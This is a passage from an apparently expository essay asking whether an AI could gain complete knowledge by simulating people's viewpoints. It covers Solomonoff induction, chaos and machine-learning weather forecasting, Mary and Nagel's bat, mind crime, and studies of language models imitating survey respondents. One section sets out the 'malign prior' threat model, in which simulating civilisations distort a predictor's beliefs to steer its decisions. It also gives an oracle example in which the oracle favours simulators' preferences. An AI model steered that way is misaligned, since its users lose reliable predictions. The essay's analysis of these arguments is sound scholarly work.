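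The prior is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute K(s) for any string. Then another program, perhaps only a few thousand bits long, could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million. But no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string, so this is impossible. M(x) has a similar problem. The AI could run all programs a few steps at a time and add up the weights of those that print the record. The total would rise towards M(x), but without solving the halting problem, the AI could not tell how much further it would rise.

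The prior's defenders reply that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data, and that a computer can approximate the prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge with more data. This seems right, and it means any AI someone could build would lose at least part of the guarantee.

### Programs with an interest in the prediction

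Some of the programs in Solomonoff's prior compute whole universes, and some of these universes may contain intelligent beings. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could distort the prior on purpose. Mark Xu expanded the argument in a 2020 post, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and Cole Wyeth restated it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth calls the universe of the AI Predictoria and the universe of the beings Adversaria. The argument goes as follows:

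1. A short program computes Adversaria, where a civilisation evolves that wants to influence other universes.
2. The civilisation works out who in those universes might use the prior for important decisions, and simulates them with exactly the observations they would have.
3. At a moment of its choosing, it changes what the simulated observers see.
4. A program that computes Adversaria and prints a simulated observer's record matches the real AI's record up to that moment. If this program is about as short as the one for the real history, the AI will give the altered continuation a substantial probability.

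In the ferry case, some of the programs that match everything the AI has seen might predict a disaster if the ferry sails, because someone in Adversaria wants the AI to suspend the service.

Wyeth thinks it is unclear whether the true program would be shorter than one containing an extra universe. The extra universe adds length, but the true program must also specify where in Predictoria the observations come from, and in principle they could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a dust cloud. Adversaria simulates only decision-makers, so its program saves some of the bits needed to locate one.

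Wyeth also lists what Adversaria would need. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it fairly early, because a very late time takes many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never visit, have a lot of spare computing power, and perhaps coordinate with other civilisations that have the same idea. The AI would also have to work out what Adversaria's inhabitants want. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

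The guarantee above is another reply. An Adversaria program loses all its weight when one of its predictions fails, so these programs can cause only a limited number of bad mistakes. But whoever writes them could save the interference for the decisions that matter most, and Wyeth notes that the AI might take many years to learn that nobody is interfering. Also, the guarantee applies only to computable worlds, and a world that contains a machine running Solomonoff's method is not computable.

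The argument also requires that understanding the prior well enough to control it take less computing power than using it, and the post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether such a gap exists. One response is that such gaps are very common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ widely in efficiency.

David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. In his example, humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether its president will later be happier with a decision to fight some aliens or to surrender. The oracle reasons that simulated oracles probably far outnumber real ones, and that the simulators probably prefer the aliens' values. So it predicts that the president will be happier with surrender, because the simulators would arrange that. Matolcsi proposes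 weighting each possibility by its stakes as well as its probability. Far more is at stake if the war is real, so humanity should mostly decide as if it is.

That remedy may fix the choice, but it doesn't address premise 3, since the oracle would still believe it was probably in a simulation. The Adversaria argument also looks weak to me as a prediction about real AI systems, because no real system can compute the prior. None of the replies above depends on this objection.

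The argument does show that two programs can match every observation so far but predict different next ones. The record can't decide between them, so the AI has only their weights to go by.

### What two witnesses are worth

The same rule works with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the AI starts with a probability of 0.2 that the steering failed, perhaps because one in five such collisions has that cause. The captain then reports that the wheel went dead. A captain would report this with probability 0.9 if the steering had failed and 0.3 if it had not, since he might be mistaken or might be protecting himself. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault is now

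(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

The passenger reports a bang from below deck, which has a probability of 0.6 if there was a fault and 0.2 if there wasn't. If the two reports are independent once the cause is given, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.108 / 0.156 ≈ 0.69.

The calculation is simpler in odds. The AI starts with odds of 1 to 4 for a fault. Each report is three times as likely with a fault as without one, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 after the first report and 9 to 4 after the second.

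Suppose the passenger heard no bang and is only repeating what the captain told everyone on the quay. Once the captain had spoken, the passenger would have said the same thing whatever the cause, so the probability stays at 0.43. It would stay there even if a hundred passengers repeated the captain. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that the passenger is repeating the captain, the probability is exactly 0.5. To choose between these figures, the AI has to know who spoke to whom before the interviews.

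The AI might try to do without the interviews by simulating every report that the two witnesses could give:

| Captain reports | Passenger reports | Probability of both reports | Probability of a fault, given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dead wheel | bang | 0.156 | 0.69 |
| dead wheel | no bang | 0.264 | 0.27 |
| working wheel | bang | 0.124 | 0.10 |
| working wheel | no bang | 0.456 | 0.02 |

If it multiplies the last two columns row by row and adds up the results, it gets 0.2, the same probability of a fault it started with. This happens with any numbers. The probability of a report times the probability of a fault given that report is the probability of both together, and adding these up over all possible reports gives the probability of a fault. A plain average of the last column would give 0.27 because it treats the four pairs of reports as equally probable, which they aren't.

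Simulation can still help the AI interpret a report. An AI with a good model of ferry captains could simulate a thousand of them with a steering fault and a thousand without, and count how many in each group report a dead wheel. Those counts could supply the figures 0.9 and 0.3. But the model has to come from data about real captains, and the starting probability also matters. If only one collision in fifty were due to the steering, the same two independent reports would raise the probability of a fault to only 0.16.

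### Predicting what follows

The AI also has to know what will happen tomorrow. Even if it knows the laws of nature perfectly, its forecast has to start from the present state of the world, which it can only measure approximately. In a chaotic system, a small error ε in the starting state typically grows to about εe^(λt) after a time t, where λ is a positive number that measures how chaotic the system is. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the resulting limit on prediction. If δ is the largest error that the forecaster can accept and C is a constant, forecasts are useful up to the time

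T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε).

Forecast length grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even large improvements in measurement add little time. The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten doubling times. If the error doubles every day, that adds about ten days, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty.

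Ganguly also argues that no agent can compute its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment, but the proof is only a sketch. Even if the result holds, it is a limit on general procedures, like Rice's theorem, and doesn't rule out finding the horizon in a particular case. Weather forecasters, for example, estimate theirs by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

Heninger and Johnson based their argument mainly on chaos in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, which introduced an investigation by the research group AI Impacts. They considered a superintelligence with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. It would face errors from its instruments, its theories, rounding and outside influences it had left out. Even if it removed all of these, quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms would remain, and chaos can amplify that to a visible size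 surprisingly quickly. They said that weather simulations, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

They accepted that a superintelligence could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how many stormy days a harbour has in a year. But this fails in some systems, because their statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

They reported that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but left open whether the whole brain does. If it does, a simulation of the captain that began with a tiny error would gradually drift away from the real captain. It might still show what a man like him tends to do, but not what he will do on a particular day.

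### Steering instead of predicting

Several commenters on *superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that intelligence is largely about acting on the world, and that an agent can steer what it can't predict. A good pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where the next shot is easy to control, without calculating its path a minute ahead. One commenter described chaotic systems as especially steerable, since a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later.

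Suppose an error doubles every day, and an agent can measure the system each morning to within ε. By the next morning, the system may be 2ε off course. If the agent measures and corrects it every morning, the error never gets much beyond 2ε. If the agent stops correcting it, the system may be about 1,000ε off course after ten days. Steering requires only one-day forecasts, so an agent can keep the system on course for much longer than it could predict the system's path without intervening.

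Other commenters pointed out its limits. An agent that pushes only once can control the outcome only as far ahead as it can predict the push's effects. After it loses contact with the system, it gradually loses its influence because the system is chaotic. Other agents may also be steering the system, and they can cancel a small push if they check the system more often.

The reply is a good answer to the idea that chaos would make a superintelligence harmless or useless. The captain crosses the harbour without predicting every eddy, because he corrects his course every few seconds. But the reply doesn't support the argument that simulating every viewpoint leads to omniscience, because an agent that steers this way needs a steady supply of new measurements and succeeds without knowing most of what will happen.

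### What machine-learning weather models have shown

Since 2023, models that learn from past weather have surprised many experts by matching or beating the best physics-based forecasts on many measures, with a small fraction of the computation. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The new models use about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, but neural networks don't need such a match.

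The traditional limit for forecasts of day-to-day weather is about two weeks. This limit comes from what meteorologists call the real butterfly effect, which is stronger than the effect the formula above describes. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added one day and each further halving added half as much time as the last, even endless halvings would add only two days in total.

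Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They ran the machine-learning model GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020. Then they compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted over 32 days, remained useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33.

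However, the researchers could find these starting states only because they already knew the weather that followed. They say that nobody can yet identify such states in real time. Some of the adjustments also seem to correct flaws in GraphCast. When the researchers put the same starting states into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The experiment illustrates the difficulty with premise 3, because some possible starting states lead to excellent forecasts, but the researchers needed to know the outcome to find them.

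Vonich and Hakim also suggest that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than meteorologists have thought. In GraphCast, errors double about once a day, with no rapid early growth. Machine-learning models in general seem to lack this early growth. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models that produce a range of forecasts, and found that errors spread to larger scales as they should but the smallest errors grew too slowly at first.

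Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested the explanation on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, whose true equations they knew. Models trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of errors. But they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than models trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. In the models without the fast variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Slow error growth in a weather model is therefore poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere.

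Four published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps was useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps was useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with the simplified atmosphere, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and its own errors can build up.

The same researchers trained models to run backwards, working out earlier weather from later weather. A backward model stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forward model. These models were worse at reconstructing the past than at predicting the future, whereas Laplace's intelligence would see both equally clearly.

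The AI at the harbour needs only a one-day forecast, which is well within the range of all but the worst of these models. Tomorrow's wind is therefore one of the easier things for it to find out. But it can't forecast whether the steering will hold unless somebody opens the compartment and looks at the pin.

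## What running a viewpoint tells the one who runs it

Suppose the AI has picked out the captain's and the passenger's actual viewpoints and is running both. According to premise 4, it now has whatever those viewpoints contain. The observations seem easy to get. If the simulated captain registers that the bow came round late, the AI can read this from the state of the program, along with his belief that the steering failed.

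But a copy can be accurate without giving knowledge. In *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski points out that someone who correctly imagines another person's feeling still doesn't know what that person feels unless he has evidence that he got it right or used a reliable method. An AI that ran the right program for the captain by luck would be in the same position. If it chose the program because it fits the captain's statement, running it adds no evidence that the statement is true.

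A viewpoint contains more than observations and beliefs about the ferry. The passenger felt afraid, and the captain thought of the man at the wheel as "I". It is less clear that an AI could get either of these by running a program.

### The bat and the colour scientist

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel proposed that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, using the echoes of their high-frequency shrieks to work out the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects. A person can learn all this, and can also try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects by mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel argued that imagining this would show only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat to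 be a bat.

Nagel treated a point of view as a type that many individuals can share, and he thought one person can often know what another's experience is like. To do so, the person must be similar enough to the other to take up their point of view, and if they can take it up only partly, their understanding will also be partial. Nagel suggested that blind people who detect objects by clicks or taps of a cane might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

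An AI studying people is like the intelligent Martians in Nagel's paper, who might learn more about the human brain than we ever will without being able to conceive of what it is like to be human. But an AI might be able to change its own structure. Nagel thought that the best evidence about bats would come from their experiences, if only we knew what those experiences were like. By simulating the passenger, the AI would be trying to get this kind of evidence about her.

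In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned about colour vision from a black-and-white television. She knows all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* notes, this includes the functional roles of brain states, meaning what causes them and what they cause. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something. If so, her earlier knowledge was incomplete even though she had all the physical information, so some information is not physical. In a 2022 survey cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82% of respondents said that Mary would not know what it is like to see red before leaving the room.

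In 1958, Herbert Feigl had described a case closer to that of the simulating AI. His Martian has no sentiments of compassion or piety and observes people commemorating the armistice. Feigl assumed that the Martian could predict all their responses, including everything they say, but held that it would still lack the kind of empathy that depends on having had such feelings. An AI that could predict the passenger's every word might likewise have no idea what her fear was like.

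An AI that has never felt fear could still be omniscient, depending on what Mary gains when she leaves the room. If she learns a new truth, the AI is missing truths about the passenger. If she gains something else, the AI may not be missing any.

### What Mary gains

Some philosophers think that Mary would gain nothing. Daniel Dennett argued that if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would know at once that it was the wrong colour. Most opponents doubt this. They can also reply that if she forms new beliefs about what red looks like when she first sees it, her earlier knowledge was incomplete. Jackson himself eventually changed sides, arguing in *Postscript on Qualia* that in our world one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information. If he is right, the AI needs the physical facts and enough power of deduction, but it doesn't need to feel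 fear. The argument then relies on premise 5 instead of premise 4.

David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he explains that someone who has tasted Vegemite can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons can't give anyone these abilities, but Lewis held that this isn't because the lessons leave out information. He imagined a device that combines a data bank, which stores and reasons about what people tell it, with a pattern recogniser, which makes a template of each pattern it encounters. The device might have a full description of a pattern but no template for it. When it encounters the pattern, it gains a template but no information. Lewis suggested that we might be rather like this device.

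An engineer could build an AI much like Lewis's device. On Lewis's account, it could know every truth about the passenger without having felt fear, so it would not need to reproduce her fear to become omniscient. The engineer might be able to give it the abilities too by copying the template from another machine.

Earl Conee objected with the example of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she becomes able to imagine it when someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy red and fire red. Conee argued that she doesn't know what it is like to see cherry red until she actually imagines it. If so, an AI that had stored a program for the passenger and was able to run it would still have to run it to know what the passenger's experience is like. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects instead that people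 acquire these abilities because they already know what the experience is like. In that case, pointing to the abilities doesn't settle whether what they know is a fact.

Conee proposed that Mary gains acquaintance, a kind of knowledge that consists neither of facts nor of abilities. Being acquainted with something means being familiar with it in the most direct way possible, which for a quality of experience means experiencing it. On this view, Mary could know every fact about red before her release. An AI could likewise know every fact about the passenger's fear, but it would be acquainted with the fear only if it had felt it. One reply is that acquaintance lets Mary learn further facts, such as the fact that other people's experiences of tomatoes have this quality.

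Many physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, accept that Mary learns something but say she has learned an old fact under a new concept. Someone may know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both names refer to Venus. In the same way, Mary already knew the fact about red experiences in physical terms, and she now knows it through a concept she could get only by having such an experience.

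The implication for the AI depends on what counts as a proposition. If two sentences that describe the same fact express the same proposition, the AI can know every proposition about fear without having felt fear. If sentences that use different concepts express different propositions, the AI doesn't know some truths about the passenger, even though it knows every fact that makes them true. The usual definition of omniscience is compatible with either way of counting propositions.

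Critics object that two ways of thinking about one thing normally rely on two of its properties. We can think of Venus as the morning star or the evening star, for example, because it is visible at both times. If Mary's new concept picks out red experiences by a property that her old concepts left out, she has learned about a new property after all. Brian Loar replied that such a concept refers to the experience directly, without relying on any further property. Derek Ball and Michael Tye denied that anyone needs the experience to have the concept, because people can use a concept they barely grasp by relying on others who grasp it better. An AI trained on human writing might have the concept of fear in this way. Torin Alter answered that Mary gains mastery of the concept, and defenders of Jackson's argument can say that mastery requires the experience.

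Besides having the right kind of experience, the AI needs to know which of its experiences matches the other person's. Martine Nida-Rümelin described Marianna, who also grows up without colour but then moves to a room with abstract paintings and coloured furniture. She now knows what it is like to see red and blue, but if someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, she can't tell which one matches the way the sky looks to other people. Similarly, an AI that had felt several kinds of fear might not know which kind the passenger felt, and would have to find out from evidence about her.

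### Whose experience it is

Mary learns what colours look like by seeing them herself, whereas the AI runs a program. Even if the simulated passenger feels afraid, it doesn't follow that the AI does. A neurologist who keeps a patient alive doesn't learn what the patient's pain is like, and a complete scan of the patient's brain would only put the neurologist in the same position as Mary in her room, who knows the physical facts but hasn't had the experience. The AI is in that position too, even though it can inspect every digit of the simulation. To learn what the passenger's fear is like, it would have to take on the passenger's state as its own, or at least acquire a memory of it.

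Zagzebski's theory of omnisubjectivity is the most developed account of how one mind could take up another's perspective. Her argument begins with Mary but doesn't assume that Mary learns a new fact. Mary's state of mind changes when she is released, and an omniscient God must know what the change consists in. Zagzebski holds that the only way to distinguish such states is to have them, at least in imagination. She concludes that God must be able to take up every conscious being's first-person perspective. A physicalist could reply that the change consists in physical facts, which God could know without taking up Mary's perspective. Zagzebski assumes that physicalism is false, and her argument is much weaker without that assumption.

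Zagzebski models God's knowledge on human empathy. Empathy requires attention to another person and their emotion, so somebody who catches panic from a crowd is not empathising. The empathiser also treats the fact that the other person has the emotion as a reason to feel it too, and imagines being that person rather than being in their situation. Zagzebski borrows an example from Julinna Oxley, whose friend had a difficult relationship with her mother and feels grief, anger and guilt when her mother dies. To empathise, Oxley has to imagine her friend's feelings given that history, rather than how she would feel if her own mother died.

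The empathiser keeps her own perspective while imagining someone else's. Oxley knows that she is imagining her friend's grief, and she does it out of friendship. Keeping both perspectives is how Zagzebski's account can handle false beliefs and hatred. If the captain wrongly believes that the steering failed, and hates the harbour master for blaming him, the AI could represent the belief and the hatred from the captain's perspective while rejecting both from its own. Zagzebski says that one can empathise even with the culprit of a suicide bombing. Whether a shared feeling would move the AI to act on it is a separate question.

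But the second perspective changes the one it accompanies. The captain has no sense that his hatred is a copy of someone else's, and he doesn't know that his belief is false. Zagzebski accepts that empathetic grief is never quite the same as the grief it copies, which is hard to reconcile with perfect accuracy. In *Linda Trinkaus Zagzebski, Omnisubjectivity*, a review of Zagzebski's later book, Little (2026) asks whether God knows a person's joy as that person experiences it, with all their limitations. The passenger was afraid partly because she didn't know whether she would survive. An AI that knows she survived cannot feel that fear unless it somehow sets that knowledge aside.

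A computer could run the passenger as a separate process with no access to anything she didn't know. The copy might then be exact, but the AI would be watching it from outside again. If the AI joined the two processes so that it felt the fear itself, its own knowledge would alter the fear. It might instead feel the fear in ignorance and remember it afterward, which is how people know their own past fears. Such memories can be accurate, but they are not perfect.

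### Holding incompatible viewpoints together

The captain believes that the steering failed, the harbour master believes that it didn't, and an AI that took up both viewpoints would seem to contradict itself. Keller (2025), in *On Omnisubjectivity*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- propositional omnisubjectivity is knowing every knowable proposition, including first-person ones;
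- perspectival omnisubjectivity is taking up, or at least perfectly grasping, every first-person perspective;
- phenomenal omnisubjectivity is having a perfect first-person grasp of every experience.

Keller argues that the first two are either trivial or impossible. Suppose one person knows "I am in pain", another knows "I am not in pain", and more than one person can know each of these propositions. A being that knew every such proposition would know both, and would be both in pain and not in pain. Keller considers ways to make the two consistent, such as "I, as this person, am in pain", but doubts they are worth the trouble. The AI can avoid the contradiction by recording that the first sentence is true for one person and the second for another. It then knows about both first-person beliefs without holding either.

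Keller takes phenomenal omnisubjectivity more seriously. He thinks it may be possible, and that omniscience suggests it without entailing it. But experiences can be incompatible. Suppose the harbour master was calm while the passenger was terrified. A mind that felt both at once would feel neither his undisturbed calm nor her undivided terror. The AI could feel them one after the other and compare its memories, which seems good enough for three witnesses. But it would not completely grasp all their experiences at once, as Zagzebski's God is supposed to.

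Since her 2023 book, Zagzebski has come to hold that God is a co-subject of each conscious state and so doesn't need a copy of it. An AI might conceivably share the states of a simulation running inside it. But that wouldn't make it share the states of the woman who was on the ferry, so the simulation would still have to be accurate.

### Knowing which observer one is

John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, and eventually he realised that he was the shopper. If he had forgotten his own name and the staff had announced that John Perry was making a mess, he would have known that John Perry was making a mess but kept looking. He stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

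In 1966 Norman Kretzmann used this kind of knowledge to argue against omniscience. In his example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on omniscience, Jones is in hospital with amnesia. He may know that he himself is in hospital without knowing that Jones is, and he may read in a newspaper that Jones is in hospital without realising that he himself is. So what he knows when he thinks "I am in hospital" seems to be something nobody else can know. If God must know everything that anyone knows, God would have to be Jones. Patrick Grim developed the argument in 1985 and concluded that no omniscient God exists, since people do have such knowledge.

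Perry's answer, which Zagzebski quotes, was that he and a bystander who sees him spill the sugar believe the same proposition but are in different belief states. A shopper who drops a jar can share Perry's state, which people express by saying "I am making a mess", but only Perry can believe that proposition about himself through that state. Jonathan Kvanvig similarly held that Jones has a special, direct grasp of a proposition that God also knows. Edward Wierenga's definition of omniscience allows truths to vary with perspective, and requires God to know only that "I am in hospital" is true for Jones.

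On Perry's view, a faithful simulation can turn true beliefs into false ones. The captain was right when he thought "I am steering a ferry". If a simulation of him has beliefs and is in the same belief state, it also thinks "I am steering a ferry", but it is wrong, because it is a program and isn't steering anything. The AI has to translate this thought into one about the captain before adding it to what it knows. To do that, it must know whom it is simulating, and nothing in the captain's viewpoint reveals that.

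Keller asks whether a God who knew all the objective facts would be missing anything. Perry's ignorance mattered because he was the messy shopper he was searching for, and he would have stopped searching if he had known. God isn't the shopper, so being unable to truthfully think "I am the messy shopper" leaves no gap in God's knowledge. Keller says the same about time. Someone who knows that a meeting starts at ten but not that it is now ten may miss it, but a God outside time doesn't have meetings to attend.

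This is a convincing defence of a God outside the event. The AI doesn't need to think it is the captain either, but it is inside the world and has to act at a particular time, so it needs self-locating knowledge of its own. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world, but neither knows which god he is. If such gods are possible, knowing every proposition doesn't give an agent all the knowledge it needs.

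An AI could be in a similar position. Suppose engineers run two copies of it with identical inputs, one controlling the harbour signals and the other in a test. Each copy might know everything about both machines, including which of them controls the signals, and still not know whether its own order will stop a ferry. Simulating the captain, the passenger or the other copy wouldn't help, since both copies would get the same results. A copy could learn which one it was only from an input that reached one machine and not the other.

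### Creating subjects in order to learn from them

Someone who accepts premise 4 has a moral reason to worry about it. If the simulated passenger feels fear, the AI has created a second frightened person and thrown her to the deck. If it simulated two thousand captains to find out how often they report a dead wheel, all of them would experience a collision. Running every possible viewpoint would be far worse, because it would include every kind of agony a program could produce. Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious beings it simulates. If the simulations feel nothing, nobody suffers, but the AI may not learn what the fear was like.

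Functionalists hold that a state is fear because of its causal role. The passenger's fear arose when she saw the pier coming. It made her heart race, drew her back from the rail, and led her to say that she was afraid. If a state of the program plays the same role, then on this view the program is afraid. A functionalist can't reply that the state has the role but lacks the feeling. Lewis wrote that pain and the feeling of pain are the same thing, so any theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how it feels. His own theory took account of physical makeup as well as causal role, so it doesn't directly imply that a digital copy of someone in pain would be in pain. But on the simplest functionalist view, a detailed enough simulation of the passenger would suffer.

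Nagel argued that describing a mental state's role can't tell us whether anyone experiences it, since we could ascribe the same roles to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He accepted that such robots might in fact be impossible, but argued that we can't discover this by analysing the concept of experience. He concluded that we don't yet understand how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

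David Pearce, who hoped for a superintelligence that understood every first-person perspective, denied that a digital computer could have unified experience. When someone watches a red boat cross the harbour, different groups of brain cells process its colour, shape and motion, but the person has one experience of a moving red boat. Explaining how this happens is known as the binding problem. Pearce argued that the separate switching steps of a digital computer can never combine into one experience, however well the computer behaves. To explain why brains succeed even though their cells are also separate, he conjectured that quantum effects unite the cells' activity.

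If Pearce is right, a digital AI could run the passenger's viewpoint without harming anyone, but it would never know her fear as she did. However, nobody has shown that quantum effects in the brain last long enough or spread widely enough to support his view. Without his quantum conjecture, it is hard to see why separate cells could produce one experience but separate circuits could not. His view therefore gives little assurance that simulating two thousand captains would harm no one.

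The AI also can't settle the matter by asking the simulations. A faithful copy of the passenger would say she was afraid whether or not it felt anything, because the real passenger would say so. The AI would have to choose between theories of consciousness on other grounds. Until it could, running the simulations would risk causing suffering.

The AI could also cause the harm without gaining the knowledge. If the simulated passenger is a separate subject, she feels the fear while the AI observes her from outside. The AI learns what the fear is like only if it also shares her experience or later remembers it.

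### Learning without a full copy

The AI could avoid this problem by predicting what people would report without reproducing their experiences, as Feigl's Martian does. It could know that the passenger would describe herself as terrified, would refuse to sail tomorrow, and would rather wait four hours on the quay. If Lewis is right about Mary, this approach need not leave out any truths. It also takes much less computation than simulating a brain. How well current models predict people's answers is an empirical question.

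For a functionalist, an AI can be sure of modeling a person without creating a new subject only if the model is limited. A model can predict a passenger's answers to a questionnaire from patterns in other people's answers, without a state that plays the role of fear, but it might need such a state to predict everything she might do, moment by moment, in any situation. Making the model more complete could therefore create the subject the AI was trying to avoid, and there is no agreed test for when that would happen.

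Nagel suggested another approach, which he called an objective phenomenology. Researchers would develop concepts for describing experiences to beings who can't have them, such as sight to someone blind from birth. He dismissed comparisons like "red is like the sound of a trumpet" but thought the structure of perception would be easier to describe. For the passenger, such a description might cover how quickly her fear rose, how it narrowed her attention, and which other fears it resembled. Nagel thought the description would always leave out part of the experience.

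The AI might also have a few experiences itself, if it can have any. Since a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, it wouldn't need to repeat every frightened person's fear. It could feel mild fear once, remember it, and use evidence to work out how the passenger's fear differed. No second person would be frightened, and an AI that understood what it was doing could agree to it first. It would know her fear only partly, as one person knows another's.

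To find the cause of the collision, the AI only needs to know whether the wheel went slack. The captain can report that without anyone having to feel it again.

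## How well present AI models simulate people

Researchers have tested how well an AI can predict what people say and do by asking real people and large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, the same questions and instructing the models to imitate those people.

### Imitating people from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults who roughly matched the country's mix of age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. To simulate a participant, the researchers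 gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would. In the first version of the study, these agents reproduced people's survey answers with a reported accuracy of 85%.

That figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, participants did every task twice, two weeks apart, because people's preferences often change. Suppose the ferry passenger answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her agent matches 68 of her original answers, it scores 68/80, or 85%.

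An agent can score above 100%, and a score of 100% doesn't mean that it answers exactly as she does. Suppose she is unsure about a yes/no question and says yes 80% of the time. If she answers it twice, her answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an agent that always says yes matches her 80% of the time. Its score on that question is 0.80 / 0.68, or 118%.

The ratio also means little without knowing how well an agent could do with less information. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts agents that knew only a person's demographics at about 70%, so the interview was worth about 15 points. Park and colleagues have since rewritten their paper and rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The new results allow a fuller comparison:

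| Source of the answers | Survey answers matched | Ratio to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An agent can score 75% without any information about the person, and adding demographics barely raises the score. Using both interview and survey answers closes about two thirds of the gap between the score from guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. This is good evidence that a model can learn something about a particular person from what that person tells it.

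The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and give the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. A much shorter conversation seems to provide most of the useful information, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript.

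The interviews did not help with the economic games, in which participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations given demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. So an AI that could predict what the passenger would say about sailing again might still predict poorly whether she would board.

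### Digital twins and their distortions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested simulations on a wider range of new questions. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving the language model GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about their personality, cognitive abilities, economic preferences and other traits. Across 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their twins then answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

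The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the twins' answers rise and fall exactly with the people's. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so the twins' answers typically accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The correlation was lower for models given only demographics (0.15) and for the base model given no personal information (0.08).

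The personal data made much less difference to accuracy. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. Predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The twins scored 0.748, models with demographics 0.746, the base model 0.734 and random answers 0.629.

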